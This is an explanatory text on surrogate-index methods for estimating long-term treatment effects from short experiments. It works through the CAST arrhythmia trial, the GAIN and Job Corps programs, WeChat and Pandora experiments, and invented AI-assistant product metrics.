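The trial tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives, and the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored it. It enrolled people with a past heart attack, at least six early beats an hour, and few or no symptoms. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered by March 1989. Doctors first tried the drugs on every patient, and only the 1,727 (75%) whose early beats subsided were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. This design favored the surrogate, since the drugs had already reduced early beats in every patient in the comparison.

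After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Suppression was supposed to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but there were 33 of these events on the drugs and nine on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final counts as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

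Maloney noted that the data did not clearly establish why the drugs killed people, though he warned that a drug of this kind can itself turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm. That would be a direct effect on survival that the surrogate does not capture. A hidden cause may also have contributed to the original correlation between extra beats and deaths, since a badly damaged heart could plausibly produce more of both. Maloney also noted that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, had improved survival in similar patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats. A trial that ranked drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats could therefore have favored the harmful drugs over the helpful ones.

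*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts regulators' warning about flecainide for people with a past heart attack and a weakened heart, but objects to doctors extending the finding of harm to other heart conditions without direct evidence. This is also a comparability problem, because those doctors assume that a harm found in one population will occur in another.

### Why a permanent change strains surrogacy

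After job training ends, its effects work through the skills and jobs people came away with, whereas a new ranking algorithm or assistant model stays in place and keeps affecting people after the early measurements stop. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, argue that surrogacy "cannot reasonably hold" for such long-term treatments. Measures taken in the first two weeks can't capture the effect of what the change does in month four, so that effect reaches the outcome without passing through them.

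Tran and colleagues show that an index in this situation estimates the lasting effect of a short exposure. The historical data come from people on the old version, because the new one didn't exist yet. The index therefore projects treated users forward from where they stood at the end of the early window, as if they had gone back to the old version that day.

An index built on the first month can greatly underestimate the long-term effect of a treatment that continues. Suppose that each month on a new version adds one point to a user's satisfaction, and that half of any extra satisfaction fades by the following month. After one month, treated users are one point ahead. In the historical data, somebody who is one point ahead in month one is only 0.03 points ahead by month six, so the index predicts almost no long-term effect. But users who keep the new version gain another point every month,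 and by month six they are 1.97 points ahead. The same problem applies to harms. If each month of heavier advertising annoys people a little more, the index will wrongly predict that the annoyance fades.

A permanent change can also alter how an early measure relates to the later outcome. Tran and colleagues distinguish changes in how people's state develops from changes in how that state translates into the outcome. For example, ten visits a week may predict renewal when people come to read their friends' posts, but predict it less well once a new feed gives them a different reason to come. Some estimators model the continued exposure directly, but they assume that the dynamics in the short test persist.

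How much this matters for an AI assistant depends on how long a version lasts. If a developer replaces the model every month, an estimate of the lasting effect of a month's exposure may be close to what the developer needs. But if each new version inherits a trait, such as a flattering tone, users are exposed to that trait continuously.

Data from the delivery company DoorDash suggest that the problem is real for ordinary product changes. *Many Hands Make Light Work* points out that surrogacy implies that outcomes and treatment effects follow the same trend over time. In 196 DoorDash experiments they generally did not. Outcomes swung from day to day, while treatment effects were much steadier. After accounting for the early treatment effects, the control group's outcomes over the first 20 days did not significantly help predict the treatment effect on day 55 (p = 0.36). An index that learns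 how users' outcomes develop may therefore have learned little about how the effect of a change develops, which is what it needs to predict.

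## Computing a surrogate index, step by step

Computing a surrogate index takes little more than a regression and a subtraction. Athey and colleagues give the procedure for a company that has historical data with long-term outcomes and an experiment too recent to have produced them.

1. Collect the historical data. For each past user, list the facts known before the early period (X), the early measures (S) and the long-term outcome (Y).
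2. Fit a model that predicts Y from S and X. It estimates μ(s, x), the average outcome of past users whose early measures were s and whose prior facts were x. This function is the surrogate index.
3. Put each experimental user's own S and X into the model, which gives a predicted long-term outcome for everybody in the test.
4. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

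The model does not use the version that a person received. Leaving it out is valid only if the surrogacy assumption holds, and applying the model to new users requires comparability. The measures must also be defined the same way in both datasets. If one dataset records age in years and the other in bands, the analyst should use bands in both.

People in industry use "surrogate index" more loosely. Sigerson and colleagues note that workshop participants used it for any formula that turns short-run effects into a long-run estimate, even an autosurrogate.

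### The linear form and a worked example

With a straight-line regression and two early measures, the index is

μ(s, x) = γ₀ + γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + γₓx

Random assignment makes X the same on average in both groups, so X drops out of the subtraction and leaves

effect on the index = γ₁ × (effect on S₁) + γ₂ × (effect on S₂)

The coefficients come from the historical data and the effects come from the A/B test.

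Take an AI assistant that people pay for by the month, with invented numbers. The early measures are the number of active days in the first two weeks and the share of a user's tasks that the assistant solved. In the historical data, each extra active day goes with 0.5 more months of subscription, and going from no tasks solved to all of them goes with four more months. A new version adds 0.4 active days and lowers the share of tasks solved by 0.08. The effect on the index is

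0.5 × 0.4 + 4 × (−0.08) = 0.20 − 0.32 = −0.12 months

Active days rose, but the index predicts that people will leave sooner. Perhaps some of them came back because the first answer didn't work. A team that looked only at active days would have launched the new version.

Both the effects and the coefficients are estimates, so both add uncertainty. Suppose the A/B test has standard errors of 0.05 days and 0.01 in the share solved. If the coefficients were exact, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.21 to −0.03 months. With independent standard errors of 0.05 and 0.4 on the coefficients, it runs from −0.24 to almost exactly zero. According to Athey and colleagues, earlier work on surrogates treated the link between surrogate and outcome as known and so ignored the error in the coefficients.

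They also warn that a linear model may be too simple when the relationship differs between kinds of users. Suppose half of the users are new, and an extra active day goes with 0.8 more months for them but only 0.2 for long-standing users. The average is still 0.5. If the whole increase in activity came from long-standing users, who gained 0.8 days each, the increase is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 months rather than the 0.20 given by the average coefficient, and the index effect is −0.24. The analyst can fix this by letting the coefficients vary with X.

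### Reweighting past users

An analyst can also reweight past users until their early behaviour matches that of each group in the test, then compare their actual outcomes. Suppose the only early measure is whether the assistant solved a user's first task. In the historical data, the half of users whose first task it solved stayed nine months on average, and the other half stayed five. In the experiment, it solved the first task for 70% of the treatment group and 60% of the control group. The index predicts 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8 months for the treatment group and 7.4 for the control group, an effect of 0.4 months.

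To reweight, the analyst counts each past user whose first task was solved 1.4 times and every other past user 0.6 times. This raises the share of users with a solved first task from 50% to 70%, and the weighted average outcome is 7.8 months. Weights of 1.2 and 0.8 make the sample match the control group instead, and the average is then 7.4 months.

With many early measures, the analyst has to estimate the weights from two probabilities. The surrogate score, ρ(s, x), is the chance that an experimental user with early measures s and prior facts x was in the treatment group. The sampling score, φ(s, x), is the chance that such a person, drawn from the two datasets pooled together, came from the experiment. If ρ(x) is the chance of treatment given the prior facts alone, the weight that makes past users resemble the treatment group is proportional to

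[ρ(s, x) / ρ(x)] × [φ(s, x) / (1 − φ(s, x))]

Replacing ρ(s, x) and ρ(x) with one minus each gives the control group's weights.

Reweighting is worth the extra work when the outcome is hard to model, as with rare and very large purchases. The weights don't depend on the outcome, so the same set can be used for several outcomes. But when a new version produces behaviour that was rare in the past, φ(s, x) is close to one for that behaviour, and the estimate depends mostly on a few past users.

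### Correcting the predictions

The doubly robust version computes the index, then adds a correction from the historical data, where the analyst can compare predictions with real outcomes. Machine-learning models often shrink predictions towards the average. In the example, such a model might predict eight months for users with a solved first task and six for the others, instead of nine and five. The effect on the index would then be 0.1 × (8 − 6) = 0.2 months, half the correct 0.4.

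In the historical data, users with a solved first task stayed a month longer than predicted, and the others stayed a month less. The correction multiplies each error by the difference between the treatment and control weights, which is 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2 for users with a solved first task and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for the others. The weighted errors average 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) × (−1) = 0.2 over all past users, which brings the estimate back to 0.4 months.

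Chen and Ritzwoller (2022), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, derived the general form of this correction and fixed an error in an earlier version of Athey and colleagues' formula. The corrected estimate is called "doubly robust" because it converges to the right value in large samples if either the outcome predictions or the probabilities are right. This robustness covers only errors in the fitted models, so the correction doesn't help if surrogacy or comparability fails. Chen and Ritzwoller also recommend cross-fitting, which means splitting the data into parts and correcting each part with models trained on the others, so that overfitting doesn't bias the correction.

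One test of the method used artificial data modelled on an anti-poverty program in Pakistan, with 854 households, 21 measures taken after two years and an outcome taken after three. In the usual setting, where the historical data don't record who got the treatment, plain regression estimated the effect on household assets about as well as the doubly robust version did. For household consumption, the doubly robust version was much less biased, but its total error was similar. Some versions also produced confidence intervals that contained the true value too rarely. A developer with a dozen early measures and plenty of historical data probably loses little by starting with a regression. The doubly robust correction becomes more valuable when a flexible machine-learning model makes the predictions.

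A similar correction is possible when some late outcomes from the experiment itself have arrived. Prediction-powered inference predicts the outcome for everybody, then uses the few real outcomes to remove the average error in each group. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* cites work that places this method and the surrogate index at opposite ends of a spectrum. The index is less noisy but has a higher risk of bias.

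### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tried the procedure on the California job-training program, whose long-term effect they already knew. The program, Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), helped welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. The research organization MDRC evaluated it with a randomized trial in six counties. Riverside's program urged people to take any job they could find, while other sites put more weight on training. Riverside had 4,405 people in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group, and unemployment insurance records covered their work and earnings for 36 quarters (nine years). Over that time, the Riverside program raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2) and average quarterly earnings by $249 (standard error about $84).

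The researchers then treated Riverside as the new experiment and hid its late outcomes. For the historical data, they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and hid who had been in the program. The two populations differed substantially in ethnicity and in previous work and income. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first quarters after assignment, and the researchers varied how many quarters they used.

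The table compares the estimated effects on employment with the benchmark of 0.064. The naive estimate of the nine-year effect is the average effect so far.

| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index | Standard error of the index | Reweighting | Doubly robust | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.004 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.104 |
| 6 | 0.061 | 0.006 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.117 |
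| 12 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.108 |
| 24 | 0.064 | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.072 | 0.085 |

At six quarters, the naive estimate was nearly twice the true effect, because the program's effect was large at first and then faded. The naive estimate took more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the benchmark, while the three surrogate methods took five. The pattern was the same for earnings. With six quarters of data, the naive estimate was $327 a quarter and the index estimate was $239, compared with a true effect of $249.

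The index does better because it weights early jobs by how well they predicted long-term employment in the historical data. Athey and colleagues published a simulated version of the Riverside records, which can be used to fit a regression on six quarters of employment. The model predicts that somebody with no job in any of the six quarters will work in 13% of the 36 quarters, and that somebody with a job in all six will work in 69%. A job in the sixth quarter adds 23 percentage points to the prediction and a job in the second adds only two, so the index depends most on whether somebody still has a job at the end of the early period.

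The choice of method mattered much less than the length of the early data. At six quarters the three methods' estimates differ by 0.004, while extending the data from one quarter to six changes the index by 0.050. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year result. Without it, they would have seen the index climb from 0.047 at four quarters to 0.055 and then 0.061, which suggests the early period was still too short, and they would have had to wait until about the twelfth quarter to see it level off. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* adds that an accurate prediction in one study doesn't imply that similar predictions will work in others.

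### A precise estimate that is wrong

With one quarter of data, the index estimate is 0.011, with a standard error of 0.003 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005 to 0.017. The true effect is nearly six times the estimate and almost 18 standard errors above it. An analyst without the later data would have confidently reported that the program barely worked.

The standard error shows how much the estimated effect on the index would vary from sample to sample. It doesn't include the bias, which is the difference between the effect on the index and the effect on the outcome. A poor set of surrogates can even make the standard error smaller. If the only early measure had no relation to the outcome, the regression would give it a coefficient near zero and predict nearly the same outcome for everybody with the same prior facts. The estimated effect and its standard error would then both be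 close to zero. Quadrupling the number of users in the experiment would roughly halve the standard error but leave the bias unchanged.

The surrogacy test described earlier measures the effect that the index missed. Among people with the same first-quarter measures, the treated group still did better by 0.052. Adding the index's 0.011 gives 0.063, almost exactly the benchmark. For earnings, the index gave $42 and the leftover effect was $186. With six quarters of data, the leftover effect on earnings fell to $13. But the earnings data failed the comparability test at six quarters, because people in Riverside earned $74 a quarter less than people elsewhere with the same early record, a gap of 3.6 standard errors.

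A good index is also precise partly because it assumes surrogacy. It replaces each person's outcome with a prediction, which removes the variation that the surrogates don't explain. If surrogacy holds, that variation is only noise, and the gain in precision is real. In the Riverside data with six quarters of surrogates, Athey and colleagues calculate that knowing surrogacy to be true would cut the standard error by two-thirds. If surrogacy fails, using predictions also removes part of the treatment effect.

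### How large the bias can be

When the assumptions fail, the procedure still estimates something definite, namely the effect of the change on the index. The index is a weighted mix of early measures, and the question is how far the effect on that mix lies from the effect on the outcome. Athey and colleagues show that in an experiment with random assignment

true effect − index effect = surrogacy part + comparability part

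Each part is an average over the people in the experiment:

surrogacy part = average of D(S, X) × ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) / [ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))]

comparability part = average of G(S, X) × (ρ(S, X) − ρ(X)) / [ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))]

D and G are differences in late outcomes between people with the same early measures and prior facts. D is the difference between treated and untreated people, and G is the difference between people in the experiment and past users. When the treated and untreated groups are the same size, ρ(X) is one half, and the two multipliers simplify to 4ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) and 4(ρ(S, X) − ½).

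The reminder example illustrates the formulas. The index predicted 40 more long-term users per hundred, but the true effect was zero. In an experiment with equal groups, people make two, ten or 18 visits in the first week.

| First-week visits | Share of people | ρ(s) | D | G | Surrogacy part | Comparability part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (busy, no reminders) | 25% | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
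| 10 (a mixture) | 50% | ½ | −40 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 18 (free time, reminders) | 25% | 1 | – | −40 | 0 | −20 |

At ten visits, 20 in 100 treated people stay, against 60 in 100 untreated people, so D is −40. At 18 visits, the straight line fitted to past users predicts that 100 in 100 will stay, but only 60 do, so G is −40. Each failure accounts for 20 points, and together they cancel the index's prediction of 40.

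The multipliers also show when a failed assumption matters most. A direct effect of the change biases the estimate most when the two groups have similar early measures, because ρ(S, X) is then close to one half for everybody. In that same case, a failure of comparability, meaning a difference between past and present users, has almost no effect on the estimate.

Nobody can observe D or G without the late outcome, but an analyst can ask how large they would have to be to change a decision. If D is never larger than c in either direction, the true effect lies within

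index effect ± c × average of ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) / [ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))]

For the AI assistant, suppose the two groups are the same size and the early measures barely predict who got the new version, so that ρ(S, X) is 0.45 for some users and 0.55 for others. The multiplier is then 0.99, and the true effect lies within about c of −0.12 months. The conclusion that the new version shortens subscriptions therefore holds if any direct effect is smaller than about 0.12 months. The comparability multiplier, which is the average of |ρ(S, X) − ρ(X)| / [ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))], is only 0.2, so a gap of half a month between past and present users could move the estimate by at most 0.1 months.

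The hard part is choosing c. If the outcome can take any value and the analyst sets no limit, the bounds exclude nothing. An outcome with only two values, such as having a job or not, has natural limits, but they are wide. For GAIN with six quarters of data, dropping surrogacy leaves a range from −0.186 to 0.124, and dropping comparability leaves −0.076 to 0.194. Both ranges include serious harm, but the index's own estimate of 0.061 was very close to correct. The bounds show only what the data can exclude without the assumption, which is very little here.

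### Changes that stay in place

These bounds do not fix the problem with a permanent change, for which the index estimates only the lasting effect of a short exposure. A related problem can arise when past users in the historical data received further help after the early period. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that the index attributes the effects of this later help to the early measures and so tends to exaggerate a new change's effect. Suppose the assistant's developer used to send discounts to active users, and 0.2 of the 0.5 months per active day came from those discounts. If the developer has stopped sending them, an extra active day is now worth only 0.3 months, and the index effect is −0.20 rather than −0.12. The paper proposes estimating the effects of the later help separately and removing them from past outcomes before fitting the index.

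For permanent changes, researchers use the experiment itself to learn how users develop on each version. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, call their version longitudinal surrogates. They fit one model that predicts next week's early measures from this week's, and another that predicts the outcome, separately for the treatment and control groups. They then run the models forward, feeding each week's predictions into the next. In the earlier satisfaction example, where each month on the new version adds a point and half of any lead fades, the rule for treated users is

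next month's lead = 0.5 × this month's lead + 1

The lead starts at zero and rises to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, reaching the true 1.97 in month six. The ordinary index falls short because it projects treated users forward using the control group's rule.

This needs a step-by-step form of surrogacy, in which past exposure affects the future only through the measures at each step. The weekly rules must also stay the same after the test ends. Holidays can break that requirement, so the researchers also offer a weaker one that allows outside events to shift both groups equally.

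They tested the method in the search box of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. A new version showed people the small embedded apps they had used recently, and 1.3 million users took part for seven weeks. The outcome was the number of days a week a person searched. On a disguised scale, the chained model used the first two weeks to predict an effect of 1.347 in week seven, and the true effect was 1.278. They compared the model with constant extrapolation, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

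| Weeks of data used | Bias: chained model | Bias: constant extrapolation | Mean squared error: chained model | Mean squared error: constant extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.479 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| 3 | 0.199 | 0.401 | 0.324 | 0.263 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.393 | 0.314 | 0.243 |

The chained model was much less biased in every case. But with three or four weeks of data, constant extrapolation did better on mean squared error, which reflects noise as well as bias, so a team that has to make a single decision might reasonably prefer it. The evidence is limited, since WeChat Search had run only two long tests of this kind.

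Tran and colleagues treat the same problem as one in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to value a course of action over time. A user's state is everything measured about that user in a given period. The method assumes the Markov property, meaning that next month depends only on this month's state and version and not on anything earlier. It also assumes that the difference between the groups keeps developing by the rules seen in the test. The long-term value of keeping a user in state s on version a is then

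q(s, a) = (average outcome this month) + γ × (average q(s′, a) over next month's states s′)

where γ is a number between zero and one that gives later months less weight. The long-term effect is (1 − γ) times the average of q(s, 1) − q(s, 0) over users' starting states. With γ = 0.9, the satisfaction example gives 0.18 for a version that people use for one month and 1.82 for one that they keep.

A short test supplies the data for this, which are records of a state, a version, an outcome and the next state. The analyst adjusts an estimate of q until both sides of the equation agree on average, then adds a doubly robust correction because a permanent change leads people into some states more often than the test did. Every kind of user also has to receive the new version during the test. If only newcomers received it, the model would have no evidence about how long-standing users respond.

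In a simulated streaming service, the method matched the true effect of changes that lasted anywhere from one period to forever, using only two periods of data. The surrogate index gave the same estimate for every duration, which was correct only for the shortest. In a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the index was correct for ventilation alone, where the length of treatment made no difference, but biased for ventilation with antibiotics, where the length changed the effect.

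These simulations mostly satisfied the method's assumptions. When Tran and colleagues hid a part of the state that drove later outcomes, the estimates became severely biased and understated the treatment's benefit.

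## How a confounded surrogate misleads

In the reminder example, free time explained the whole correlation between early visits and later use. More often, early use also has a good or bad effect of its own, and the hidden cause biases the estimate of that effect. We can use a small model to calculate how large the bias is and when it is large enough to make us forecast a gain from a harmful change.

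### A model with one hidden cause

Let U be a user's free time, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. Early use is

S = U + E

where E stands for everything else that affects use that week, such as a friend's recommendation or a bad cold. E has nothing to do with free time, and it also has a variance of one. The long-term outcome is

Y = −0.1 S + 0.6 U

Free time makes people more likely to stay, while early use itself makes them slightly less likely to, perhaps because they tire of the product. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) uses a linear model of the same form, with several early measures and many experiments.

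The historical data contain S and Y but not U. Half of the variance in early use comes from free time, so a user whose early use is one unit above average has, on average, half a unit more free time. The slope that the analyst finds across users is

−0.1 + 0.6 × ½ = +0.2

Now the company makes a change that raises everybody's early use by 0.5 and doesn't change their free time. The A/B test measures the 0.5 correctly. The index forecasts a gain of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 in the long-term outcome, but the change lowers it by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

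The same error can lead a company to reject a good change. If a new version lowers early use by 0.5, the index forecasts a loss of 0.10, although the true effect is a gain of 0.05.

### When the error only exaggerates and when it reverses the sign

In this model, β is the true effect of early use, δ is the effect of the hidden cause on the outcome, and r is the share of the variance in early use that comes from the hidden cause. The slope across users is β + δr. The table keeps δ at 0.6 and gives the forecast for a change that raises early use by 0.5.

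| β | r | Slope across users | Forecast | True effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 1/2 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.05 | Four times too large |
| 0 | 1/2 | +0.30 | +0.15 | 0 | A gain that doesn't exist |
| −0.1 | 1/2 | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.05 | Wrong sign |
| −0.1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | Harm missed |
| −0.1 | 1/11 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.05 | Harm about half as large as it is |
| −0.4 | 1/2 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.20 | Harm a quarter as large as it is |

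If early use helps people and the hidden cause helps them too, confounding can only exaggerate the benefit. The sign reverses when early use does harm and the hidden cause's contribution, δr, is larger than that harm. Confounding can also make a benefit look like harm. People who struggle with a task may send an assistant more messages and also do worse later, so extra messages could look harmful across users even if each one helped.

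The values of r show why variation from other sources is useful. A cold or a friend's recommendation changes someone's early use without changing their free time, much as an experiment would. More of this variation brings the slope closer to the true effect.

Exaggeration may do little damage if a company only wants to know whether to launch. Sigerson and colleagues report that two organizations with indices fitted across users found that effects on those indices were highly correlated with long-term effects in A/B tests. They judged this by whether launch decisions agreed, which can happen even when the estimates are inaccurate. The size of the effect matters when a change has a cost. In the table's top row, the forecast gain is 0.20 but the real gain is 0.05, so a company that accepts a cost of 0.10 ends up worse off.

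Exaggeration can also make an index with several measures rank changes in the wrong order. Suppose that visits and solved tasks are each truly worth 0.1 per unit, but free time confounds only visits, so the index values a visit at 0.4 and a solved task at 0.1. The index forecasts a gain of 0.08 from a change that adds 0.2 visits and 0.06 from a change that adds 0.6 solved tasks, but the true gains are 0.02 and 0.06. Both forecasts have the right sign, but a company that uses them to choose one change to launch will pick the worse one.

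### More data and more controls

A larger dataset doesn't reduce this error. In the original model, the standard error of the slope is about 0.3 divided by the square root of the number of past users. If the A/B test measured the effect on early use exactly, a typical 95% confidence interval for the change looks like this.

| Past users | Interval for the effect | Distance from forecast to true effect, in standard errors |
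|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.097 to 0.103 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0997 to 0.1003 | 1,000 |

The true effect is −0.05 throughout. The interval narrows around 0.10, so the analyst becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

Controlling for facts known before the change helps, but it can take several of them to get the sign right. Suppose last month's use is another measure of free time, as noisy as this week's use. Including it in the regression lowers the slope from 0.2 to 0.1, which still has the wrong sign. With four such measures, each with independent noise, the slope is zero. It becomes negative, correctly showing that early use does harm, only with five or more. Real months of use share much of their noise, so in practice the number would be higher.

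### Why full mediation does not remove the error

In this model the change affects the outcome only through early use, which statisticians call full mediation. As in the reminder example, full mediation doesn't make early use a valid surrogate.

Suppose that, among 1,000 people, 100 have an ear infection and 100 have a throat infection, and that having one makes the other no more or less likely, so ten people have both. Everybody with either infection goes to an ear, nose and throat clinic, and nobody else does. Among the 100 patients with an ear infection, ten have a throat infection. Among the 90 patients without one, all 90 do, because nobody goes to the clinic without an infection. The two infections are therefore strongly related among the patients even though they are unrelated in the population. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes*, which uses the clinic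 as an illustration, adds that, in the same way, a genetic variant may be as good as randomly distributed in the population but not among the people in a particular study.

Early use is a collider, like clinic attendance. A heavy early user who didn't get the change must have another reason for using the product so much, most likely free time. In the model, treated users have on average 0.25 units less free time than untreated users with the same early use, because the change supplied 0.5 units of that use and free time accounts for half of the rest. Their long-term outcome is therefore lower by 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is the difference between the forecast of +0.10 and the true effect of −0.05.

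*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* gives a shorter proof, with S = T + U and Y = S + U, where T is one for treated people and zero for the others. The treatment raises everyone's outcome by one, entirely through S. But among people with S = 3, the treated have a lower outcome (U = 2, Y = 5) than the untreated (U = 3, Y = 6). An index fitted to untreated people would estimate Y = 2S and so forecast a gain of two instead of one.

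The free-time model meets two of the three conditions in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* that together rule out the surrogate paradox. It fails the other because treated users do worse than untreated users with the same early use.

### A benefit that the index missed

A randomized trial of Job Corps, a training program for disadvantaged young people in the United States, recorded earnings for four years. Hung and Chen split the trial's data at random into two parts, then hid the fourth-year results in one and who had been offered the program in the other. The random split guarantees that the two parts are comparable, so any large error has to come from a failure of surrogacy.

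In the trial, the program raised fourth-year earnings by $15.30 a week (standard error $5.49). An index built on earnings and employment in the second and third years gave an estimate of $7.05 (standard error $3.70). For the share of weeks employed, the index gave an increase of 0.8 percentage points, compared with a true increase of 2.9.

Hung and Chen think the likely cause is unmeasured ability. Training keeps people out of work for a while, so low early earnings can reflect either low ability or time spent learning. Data that pool both groups make low early earnings look like a worse sign for trainees' future earnings than they are. Controlling for whether people had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their mother tongue moved the estimate only to $7.30. A different method, which treated the same two facts as noisy measures of ability, gave $16.43, with a standard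 error more than twice that of the index.

A direct effect could also explain the gap. Training might have given people skills that raised their earnings in the fourth year but not earlier. Hung and Chen found that the program's remaining effect, given the early measures, fell from $8.60 to about zero once they adjusted for ability. But the standard error of the second figure was $9.47, so the data can't rule out a direct effect as large as the whole gap.

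### The Pandora advertising experiment

An experiment at the internet radio service Pandora allows a much larger comparison between experimental and observational estimates. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which covered almost 35 million listeners and ran for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to three, four or six commercial breaks an hour, with one ad per break, two ads per break, or breaks that alternated between one and two. Each of the nine combinations got 1% of listeners, and another 10% were a control group on the existing schedule. Listeners stayed in their group throughout. Because advertisers didn't fill every slot, the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

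Each extra ad per hour reduced listening time in the final month by 2.08% and the number of days on which people listened by 1.91%. The effects grew for more than a year before they settled, and a test of a month or two would have underestimated them by a factor of three. Each extra ad per hour also raised the share of listeners with a paid, ad-free subscription by 0.145 percentage points and the share who stopped listening by 0.34 points.

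The researchers then asked what Pandora would have concluded without the experiment. They used the 18 million control listeners, who were all on the same schedule but heard different numbers of ads because advertisers wanted some audiences more than others. The table gives the estimated percentage effect of one extra ad per hour, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Listening time | Days listened |
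|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.08 (0.12) | −1.91 (0.07) |
| Plain regression across listeners | −3.46 (0.04) | −1.10 (0.01) |
| Regression with past listening, age and zip code | −6.25 (0.32) | −4.22 (0.01) |
| Instrument: average ads for the listener's age group and region | −11.51 (0.84) | −8.85 (0.51) |
| Changes within each listener over 20 months | −6.63 (0.06) | −2.36 (0.02) |

The within-listener method covers only people who were already listening in May 2014. The experiment's estimates for these people were −2.34 and −2.12, so the method was nearly right about days but almost three times too high for listening time. The method also benefited from the experiment, because Goli and colleagues used it to learn that they should leave 20 months between observations.

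One probable reason for the errors is that listening time affects how many ads people hear per hour. Advertisers cap how often the same person hears a campaign, so people who listen for many hours run out of eligible ads and hear fewer per hour. Longer listening is then correlated with fewer ads per hour even if the ads drive nobody away.

Some results had the wrong sign. In the plain regression, more two-ad breaks were associated with more listening, whereas in the experiment each additional two-ad break per hour reduced listening time by 4.1%. Among control listeners, more ads were associated with fewer subscriptions. With control variables added, the estimate was −0.145 points, the same size as the experimental effect but in the opposite direction, and its standard error was so small that the true effect was hundreds of standard errors away. Goli and colleagues point out that the wrong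 result was still plausible, since annoyed listeners might never form the habit that leads people to pay.

The regressions estimated the effect of ads on listening, while a surrogate index needs the effect of early behaviour on later behaviour, so the experiment did not test an index. But both estimates depend on comparing users who also differ in other ways, and Pandora had far more data and better controls than most companies could use to build an index. Sigerson and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that companies should expect bias when they fit an index across users.

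### The same mechanism in an AI assistant

For an AI assistant, the hidden cause may be users' skill. In an invented example, half of the users are experts in their work and half are novices. In their first two weeks, experts finish 90 of every 100 tasks because they write clearer requests and notice wrong answers, while novices finish 60. Six months later, on a test of the same work without the assistant, experts score 80 and novices 50. Across all users, each additional task finished per hundred is associated with one more point on the test.

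A new version corrects more of its own mistakes, and everybody finishes five more tasks per hundred. The index forecasts a gain of five points on the test. If each of those tasks adds only 0.2 points, and expertise accounts for the rest of the difference between the two groups, the true gain is one point. If the new version finishes more tasks by doing the steps novices used to learn from, the true effect could be negative, but the index would still forecast a gain of five points. A developer who then trained the assistant to finish more tasks would be relying on the same inflated slope.

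Recording people's job or experience would remove only part of the bias, because skill also varies among people with the same job title.

### Signs of trouble

An analyst can look for this problem before late outcomes arrive by asking why some past users scored high on the early measure. If the main reason is something about the person, such as skill, free time or need, and the new change won't alter it, the index probably overstates the change's effect.

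The early measure may also correlate with past use, which it cannot have caused. In the model, users with one more unit of use this week had, on average, half a unit more last month. A strong correlation like this means that lasting differences between people drive much of the early measure. Those differences very likely also affect the long-term outcome when that outcome is retention, though the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

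A slope that keeps changing as the analyst adds controls is another warning sign, because there is little reason to think that the last available control was the last one needed. The direction of the change is a poor guide to the true slope. At Pandora, adding controls moved the estimated effect on listening time further from the truth, and using an instrument moved it further still, even though the instrument easily passed the standard test of strength. Both changes raised the estimate, so a researcher who took their agreement as evidence that the plain regression was too low would have been wrong. Comparing the slope across users with the slope across past A/B tests is more informative, because random assignment caused the changes in the surrogate in those tests.

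Once a long-term holdout exists, the most direct sign of a confounded surrogate is a failed surrogacy test. In the model, the effect left over after accounting for the early measures is −0.15, and a negative value means the index was too optimistic. In Job Corps it was +$8.60, so the index was too pessimistic. A direct effect that bypasses the early measures would also produce a leftover effect, so the test can show that an index is off but not why.

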